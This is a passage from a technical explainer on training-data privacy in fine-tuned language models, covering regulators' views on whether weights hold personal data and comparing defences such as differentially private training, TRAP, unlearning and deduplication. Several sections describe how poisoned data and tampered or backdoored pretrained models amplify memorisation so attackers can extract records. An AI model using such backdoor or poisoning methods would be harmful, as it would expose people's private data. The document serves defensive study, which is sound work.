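However, investigations can show what companies really train on and whether users understand it, which experiments can't. Researchers choose the fine-tuning data and the attacks in their experiments, so an experiment on memorisation would not have found ScatterLab's reply database or its upload to GitHub. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training. The regulators doubted that this reflected people's wishes, because many users probably didn't know they had a choice.

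### When a trained model counts as personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, privacy law may apply to the model itself as well as to its training records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

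The opinion gives no numerical threshold, but the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the data, so the clinic can't rely on a low average when it tests its model. The opinion also lists membership inference among the attacks that testing should cover. A developer whose model left about one patient in ten highly exposed, as the large skin-image classifier did, would find it hard to argue that the model was anonymous.

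The attacks the clinic has to consider also depend on how it releases the model. If only its own doctors can query the model, simple prompts and true prefixes may cover most realistic attempts. If the clinic publishes the weights, it should assume that attackers will compare the model with the original and fine-tune it to recover old records.

A test that finds no leaks may still not prove much. Suppose the clinic tries 10,000 prompts and gets no private details. If the true rate of leakage were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

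$$(1 - 0.0003)^{10{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

The clinic therefore can't rule out with 95% confidence a leak rate of nearly 3 in 10,000, which could mean almost 300 leaks over a million similar requests. An attacker who chooses prompts carefully might cause leaks more often. The clinic would learn more by focusing its tests on the records most likely to leak, such as duplicated notes and those of patients with rare conditions.

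The legal status of the weights matters most when someone asks to have their data deleted. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI says its models don't store copies of the information they learned from, and that making a model unlearn one person's details isn't currently feasible. Instead, if it can verify that the details belong to the person asking, it blocks them from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training data.

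If a model has memorised a record, blocking the output leaves the record in the weights, even though the claim about copies is true in the sense that the weights don't store documents as separate files. Blocking may be enough while OpenAI keeps the weights private, but it would not protect a patient whose clinic had already published its model.

A regulator can also act against a model without showing that it has memorised anything. In January 2025, the South Korean commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model because Alipay had built it on personal information that people hadn't agreed to provide (PIPC, 2025). In August 2026, the country's National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a legal basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National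 Assembly* (2026). But legal permission to train on patient notes would not make a model less likely to reveal them.

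## Trials of defences, with and without deliberate amplification

Researchers have tested many defences against accidental memorisation, but far fewer against deliberate amplification, where someone poisons the training data or tampers with the pretrained model. Differentially private training is the only defence with a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee also covers deliberate amplification.

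### How private training works

In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of all the records in a batch and moves the weights accordingly. An unusual note can have a much larger gradient than the others, so it can change the model more. DP-SGD, the standard private method, limits and blurs each note's effect:

1. **Clip.** The program computes a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any that is longer than a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
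2. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every weight's total. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, so a larger $\sigma$ hides each record better.
3. **Account for the budget.** Each update uses up some of the privacy budget. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, because independent noise partly cancels out. Before training starts, the developer chooses $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of updates, and a program works out how much noise they require.

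For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_1, \ldots, g_B$, the model therefore learns from

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

This protects single records. To protect a patient with several notes equally well, the clinic would have to clip the combined gradient of all that patient's notes, so it would need to know which notes belong to which patient. Szep and colleagues could not study this kind of protection because their data did not group records by person.

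### What private training costs

Private training reduces quality much more on some tasks than on others. The table shows single training runs by Szep and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Each task has its own quality score, with a maximum of 1, so the last column gives the share of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning that private training kept.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, $\varepsilon = 6$ | Improvement kept |
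|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write follow-up plans (26,306 discharge summaries) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 92% |
| Classify financial documents (about 30,000) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Fill in fields about a tumour (2,553 pathology reports) | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 46% |

Performance fell most on the smallest dataset, as expected, because each record makes up a larger share of what the model learns, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The score for follow-up plans measures how similar they are in meaning to the real plans, so a small drop could hide a clinically important mistake. Tightening the privacy budget to $\varepsilon = 2$ reduced accuracy on financial documents further, to 0.66.

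Private training also needs different settings from non-private training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried it on their mixture of ordinary applicant files and twenty random favourite numbers. With batches of 256 examples, the best private models had 14 to 20 times the loss of a non-private model. Batches of 1,024 spread the noise over more examples and reduced the loss to about twice that of a non-private model. However, these models were trained at $\varepsilon = 256$, which guarantees practically no privacy, and they still leaked the favourite numbers.

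### When the attacker supplies the model

Developers often accept a loose privacy budget such as $\varepsilon = 8$ because attacks on privately trained models usually find much less leakage than the mathematical bound allows. The standard analysis assumes that a record always pushes one particular weight as hard as clipping permits, that no other record affects this weight, and that the attacker sees every update. In an ordinary model, a record's gradient is spread over millions of weights, and its direction changes as the model learns.

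Feng and Tramèr's backdoor for membership inference produces this worst case in practice. It uses a unit that responds only to the target record, so nearly all of that record's clipped gradient is in the unit's weights. The attacker does not need to see the individual updates, because the final weights contain their sum.

A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the target record takes part in all of $T$ updates and $C = 1$. Its pushes add up to $T$, while the noise adds up to a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The signal relative to the noise is

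$$\frac{T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

With 10,000 updates and $\sigma = 60$, this ratio is about 1.7, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8 at a $\delta$ of 0.00001. The attacker could then identify the target about 25% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%. With enough noise for $\varepsilon = 1$, the figure would be about 2%, hardly better than guessing. The general inequality allows a true-positive rate of 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, so the protection is stronger than that inequality suggests, but it is still weak for a patient whom the attacker has singled out.

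Feng and Tramèr confirmed the effect on image classifiers with most of their weights frozen. An attacker who could only query the finished model measured a privacy loss close to the theoretical limit. By contrast, Panda and colleagues audited GPT-2 with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 4 and found a lower bound of only 0.97. Such audits do not justify assuming that a loose privacy budget is safe unless the pretrained model comes from a trusted source. Any proof that private training protects records better than the standard analysis guarantees would also have to rule out tampered models.

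### Three email addresses at an epsilon of 0.05

*PreCurious* reports a result that seems to contradict the privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues tampered with a GPT-2 model, which a simulated victim then fine-tuned on the Enron emails with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 0.05$). Three email addresses still passed the test for extraction, while none did when the victim started from an ordinary model.

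A budget this strict lets one record raise the probability of any result by only about 5%, apart from $\delta$. The test treated an address as ten unknown letters, or about 141 trillion possibilities. If an address appeared in only one record and the attacker knew nothing else about it, private training on that record could not have made the address guessable. Several explanations could reconcile the result with the guarantee.

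The differential privacy guarantee weakens when an address appears in many records. Ignoring $\delta$, a budget of 0.05 per record becomes 32.6 for an address in 652 records. The guarantee then lets those records change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{32.6}$, which is more than 100 trillion, so it no longer rules out extraction. In practice, fewer records are enough, because $\delta$ also grows with the number of records. Busy Enron employees sent and received far more than 652 emails, so repetition is a plausible explanation. Counting the emails that contained each address would help to test it.

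The attacker had prepared the model with a copy of the victim's emails in which only the phone numbers and email addresses were masked. The copy could still reveal whom each email concerned, and many company email addresses can be worked out from the person's name. Differential privacy doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from a published masked copy, because it covers only what the private training adds.

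Liu and colleagues estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the model's predictions, rather than by ranking every possible address. They counted an address as extracted if its estimated exposure exceeded about 47 bits, the highest exposure possible for ten random letters. An address made from a common name may score highly on such a test even if it was not in the model's training data.

The experiment does not include the same test on the tampered model before private fine-tuning. If the three addresses would already have passed it then, the private training did not leak them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against publishing masked notes than against differential privacy.

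In the same paper's membership results, private training works well against tampering. The table gives the results for financial text with small adapter layers.

| Measure | Ordinary start | Tampered start |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified at 1% false positives, no privacy | 16.6% | 96.9% |
| Members identified at 1% false positives, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity on new text, no privacy | 30.4 | 23.2 |
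| Perplexity on new text, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 68.6 | 25.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.535 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and argue that even a strict privacy budget doesn't reduce the attack to guessing. But that budget limits the AUC of any attack to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, or about 0.513, and the ordinary start also exceeded this limit, at 0.520. The reported percentages are consistent with a test with 349 members, which is small enough that chance could easily account for differences of this size.

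The paper also reports that, under private training, the tampered model repeats more of the training data than the ordinary model does. This is true for fragments of length 2, where 92% of the tampered model's output also appeared in the training data, compared with 66% of the ordinary model's. For fragments of length 50, the ordinary model matched slightly more often (21% against 18%). Loosening the privacy budget from 0.05 to 8 hardly changed these figures, so most of the matches were probably common phrases.

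Private training greatly increased the ordinary model's perplexity but raised the tampered model's only slightly, so a clinic that trains privately has even more reason to prefer the tampered one. It could get the same benefit by starting from a trusted model already trained on medical text.

### A penalty for outdoing the reference

Private training limits what a model learns from every record, whether it is learning something general or storing a patient's code. TRAP, a method from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, is designed to limit only memorisation. It includes their measure of memorisation, the target reference advantage, in the training loss.

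The clinic divides its notes into two halves and trains an ordinary model on one of them. This model becomes the reference and does not change again. The clinic then trains the model it wants to release on the other half. For each token $x_t$, the loss is

$$-\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t) + w \max\left(0,\ \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \tau\right),$$

where every probability depends on the preceding text. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the threshold $\tau$, usually zero, is the lead over the reference that the target may have without a penalty.

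While the target's lead over the reference is below the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Above it, the token's gradient is multiplied by $1 - w$, where $w$ is the penalty weight. A weight of 0.5 halves the gradient, a weight of 1 removes it and a weight of 2 reverses it. Suppose the reference gives a patient's code a probability of 1 in 10,000. With a weight of 2, training raises the target's probability to about the same level and then pushes it back down. The penalty hardly affects general patterns, such as a cough and fever suggesting pneumonia, because both models can learn them.

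The clinic doesn't have to mark which words are private, because the comparison with the reference identifies them. If the target stays within the threshold $\tau$ on every token in a span of $L$ tokens, it gives the span at most $e^{L\tau}$ times the probability that the reference does. For ten tokens and a threshold of 0.05, that is a factor of 1.65. But the penalty only discourages the model from crossing the threshold and doesn't prevent it, so this bound is not a guarantee like differential privacy.

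### How TRAP compares with simpler methods

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with more than a dozen other methods and stopped nearly all runs at their lowest validation loss. They ran four membership tests on the sensitive spans and scored each model by the most successful test, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). The table shows selected settings for two of their datasets. A lower loss means better predictions on new records.

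| Defence | Twenty clinical cases: loss | Leakage score | Twenty favourite numbers among ordinary files: loss | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.28 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
| Goldfish loss | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.72 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.11 | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| Private training | 4.57 | 0.09 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| TRAP, weight 2 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| TRAP, weight 4 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

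The undefended models had losses of 2.28 and 0.012. Private training used $\varepsilon = 8$ for the clinical cases and $\varepsilon = 64$ for the mixture. Each test has only twenty secrets, so scores below about 0.26 can't be ranked against each other.

On the mixture, early stopping could not prevent leakage, because the undefended model had already memorised the favourite numbers almost perfectly by the time its validation loss was lowest. TRAP reduced the leakage to chance level while barely raising the loss. Combining TRAP with LoRA worked better still, with a leakage score of 0.14 and a lower loss than the undefended model.

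TRAP impaired the model more on the clinical cases. At a weight of 4, the defended model gave each token of the correct diagnosis about half the probability that the undefended model did. LoRA achieved the same leakage score but lowered this probability slightly more, and private training reduced it to about a tenth. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, TRAP at a weight of 2 raised the loss only from 1.62 to 1.71, with a leakage score of 0.30, but this was a single run.

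Most of the other methods were designed to prevent overfitting. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Both act on private details and difficult but useful patterns alike, and both left the favourite numbers almost fully exposed. Goldfish loss was designed to prevent verbatim copying. It leaves a pseudorandom selection of tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns the complete text. This suits long passages better than short secrets, because if the model misses only one digit of a four-digit code, an attacker needs at most ten guesses.

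The main practical drawback of TRAP is that the released model learns from only half the data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that it still beats other methods trained on all of the data, but one of their results is an exception. On the student essays with the smallest model, LoRA with all the data had a loss of 3.30 and a leakage score of 0.15, while TRAP with LoRA on half the data had 3.37 and 0.17. The two leakage scores are too close to tell apart, and LoRA's may be too low, because the reference had seen some of the same essays and could not detect their memorisation. Even so, a clinic with little data should compare TRAP with plain LoRA before giving up half its notes.

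The split is hard to avoid. Using the original pretrained model as the reference worked worst, because the penalty then applied to everything the model learned from the task. Training two models side by side, each with the other as its reference, reduced the smallest model's leakage score only from 0.71 to 0.46 and didn't help the 1-billion-parameter model. The clinic also has to keep all of a patient's notes in the same half, or the penalty may miss details that both models have memorised.

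Nobody has yet tested TRAP against an attacker who adapts to it, for example by training comparison models with the same penalty. Such an attacker might exploit overcorrection, since the strongest settings made some training secrets *less* probable than unseen ones, which also reveals membership to anyone who checks for it. The leakage scores account for this simple reversal but not for more elaborate attacks.

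The team didn't test TRAP with poisoned data or tampered models either. The only amplification they tried was excessive training. After 40 epochs on the clinical cases, TRAP had a leakage score of 0.36 and a loss of 3.05, while a rank-8 LoRA had a score of 0.14 and a loss of 3.32. With weight decay, the score was 0.96. TRAP should in principle still work on a tampered model if the target and the reference both start from it, since only the target is trained on the patient's note. This is worth testing, and the clinic shouldn't rely on it until someone has.

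### Four defences on the same hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared private training with three methods that target personal details directly. The first is the preference training that rewards masked text. The second, unlearning, trains an already fine-tuned model to give chosen names a lower probability, using the model's earlier predictions to keep its other predictions the same. The third, which they call regularisation, alternates this kind of unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning.

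The table shows their results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on the German discharge summaries. The counts include repeats, and all rows except the first show averages over several runs.

| Training | Quality of follow-up plans | Outputs with any name from the dataset | Correct names, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 1,940 | 25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 1,562 | 46 |
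| Private training | 0.701 | 327 | 27 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 1,631 | 29 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 1,343 | 31 |

Private training removed nearly all of the increase in correct names that came from fine-tuning. The model produced 25 correct names before it had seen any of the summaries, and private training brought the count after fine-tuning down to 27. Szep and colleagues point out that even the best method reduced the number of correct names by only about 40%. The remaining names are probably mostly guesses, which no privacy method can prevent without teaching the model to avoid names altogether.

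Preference training and unlearning do teach the model to avoid names, which explains a result that at first seems to contradict the table. In a test that drew 32 random outputs per prompt, the original model produced 82 correct names. The model produced 71 after ordinary fine-tuning, 91 after private training, 43 after unlearning and 42 after preference training. Private training left the model about as likely to guess names as it was originally.

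The same distinction matters for larger models. With 8 billion parameters and given the first letter, the original model produced 83 correct names, the privately trained model 50, and the model after preference training 3. The 50 names don't show that private training had stopped working, but preference training was better at keeping names out of the answers. Unlearning was a poor choice at this size because it cut the quality score from 0.74 to 0.64.

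The unlearning experiment also doesn't show whether a model can forget a particular patient. The team trained the model to suppress 6,000 names and tested it on different ones, so they measured whether the suppression carries over to other people's names.

Regularisation failed badly. In a single run, the 1-billion-parameter model produced a correct name 2,006 times, compared with once after ordinary fine-tuning. Those outputs contained only 17 different names, so the model was repeating a few of them many times. The team attributes the poor results to the conflict between learning the text and suppressing parts of it. In each test, combining private training with preference training worked no better than the stronger of the two alone.

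The paper describes private training as unstable and sensitive to its settings, yet in repeated runs it had the most consistent results of the four. Both can be true if good settings are hard to find but work reliably once found.

None of these experiments included deliberate amplification. Private training's guarantee still holds under such amplification, but the other methods offer no guarantee. The fine-tuning attacks on chatbots show that an attacker can easily undo training that only teaches a model to withhold names. Preference training is therefore a reasonable additional defence for a service that only returns text, but a much weaker one for a model whose weights the clinic publishes.

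### Removing personal details and duplicates

If the clinic deletes a phone number before training, no later attack can extract it from the model's memory of the notes, even if the attacker poisons the data or tampers with the model. But filtering protects only the details it catches, and membership inference remains possible.

Liu and colleagues also advise against publishing masked notes if anyone may later train a model on the originals. The safest course is to train only on the masked notes.

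Deleting repeated text removes one cause of memorisation, but it doesn't protect details that occur only once or a phone number that recurs in otherwise different notes.

Liu and colleagues tested deduplication against their tampered models. Removing repeated passages lowered the success of membership inference on the original dataset, and removing shorter ones lowered it more. But even after the most thorough deduplication, the tampered model leaked more than an ordinary model trained on the data with all its duplicates.

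The remaining text, counted on its own, had a higher membership risk than before. One likely reason is that each remaining passage had fewer similar passages around it, so it stood out more. The smaller training set may also have contributed.

The same reasoning may explain why removing one person's data can expose someone else's, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses. Suppose the clinic has two notes about a rare disease and deletes one at the patient's request. The other is now the only example, and the model has to memorise it to predict it well. Similarly, if a prompt used to produce one patient's address and the clinic removes that address, the model could produce the next most likely one, which may be another patient's. Private training limits such exposure, because adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any result by much.

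### Protection against tampered models

The most direct protection is to avoid downloading a tampered model. Liu and colleagues recommend trusted sources over anonymous uploads, but explain that a careful user can still get the wrong file. The user may mistype a model's name, a package manager may automatically install a newer version that an attacker has published under the same name, or an attacker may replace the file on the platform itself.

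A checksum catches all of these if the original developer publishes it somewhere the attacker can't change and the clinic compares it with the file it loads.

Refusing to run code that comes with a model blocks only attacks hidden in that code, such as the one designed to make models memorise access keys. Choosing its own stopping rule and training method, instead of following the publisher's instructions, also lets a clinic take away some of the attacker's control.

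Other measures apply when the clinic can't be sure of the model, and researchers have tested several of them:

- **Weight decay.** With strong weight decay and LoRA on the Enron emails, Liu and colleagues identified 86% of members at a false-positive rate of 10% after tampering, compared with 38% for an ordinary start.
- **Longer fine-tuning.** Training for more epochs could in principle make a model forget its backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't adequately protect users' questions.
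- **Private training.** Zhang and colleagues also report that differential privacy didn't stop their attack without substantially reducing the model's quality. Its guarantee still holds on a tampered model, but a budget strict enough to matter may cost more than the clinic can accept.

Leaving the inputs out of the loss looks more promising against that attack, because the attack depends on the model learning to predict users' questions. This is an inference from how the attack works, so the clinic would still need to test it.

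Leaving out the inputs wouldn't stop the data traps of Feng and Tramèr, who recovered questions from models trained only to choose a category.

### Which defence helps against which threat

"Untested" in this table means that none of these experiments tried the combination.

| Defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Poisoned training data | Tampered pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Helps, but misses rare secrets | Question extraction still worked | A model made worse at the task exploits it |
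| Low-rank LoRA | Usually reduces memorisation | Failed against decoys | Weakened some attacks but not others |
| Weight decay, dropout, Goldfish loss | Little protection for short secrets | Untested | Weight decay failed; others untested |
| TRAP | Best balance in most small tests | Untested | Untested |
| Private training, $\varepsilon$ of about 1 | Strong limit for each record, often costly | Limit still holds | Limit still holds |
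| Private training, $\varepsilon$ of 8 or more | Weak guarantee, often better in practice | Weak guarantee still holds | Attacker can come close to the limit |
| Preference training or unlearning | Fewer names in answers, which may still be stored | Untested | Untested |
| Removing personal details | Protects the details the filter finds | Same protection | Same, unless a masked copy helps the attacker |
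| Removing duplicates | Reduces repeated exposure | Misses varied planted text | Reduced leakage, but not to the ordinary level |
| Loss only on answers | Less reason to memorise inputs | Untested | Should hinder question extraction; doesn't stop data traps |
| Trusted source and checksum | No effect | No effect | Reveals altered copies, but not a dishonest developer |
| Refusing remote code | No effect | No effect | Blocks malicious code, but not altered weights |
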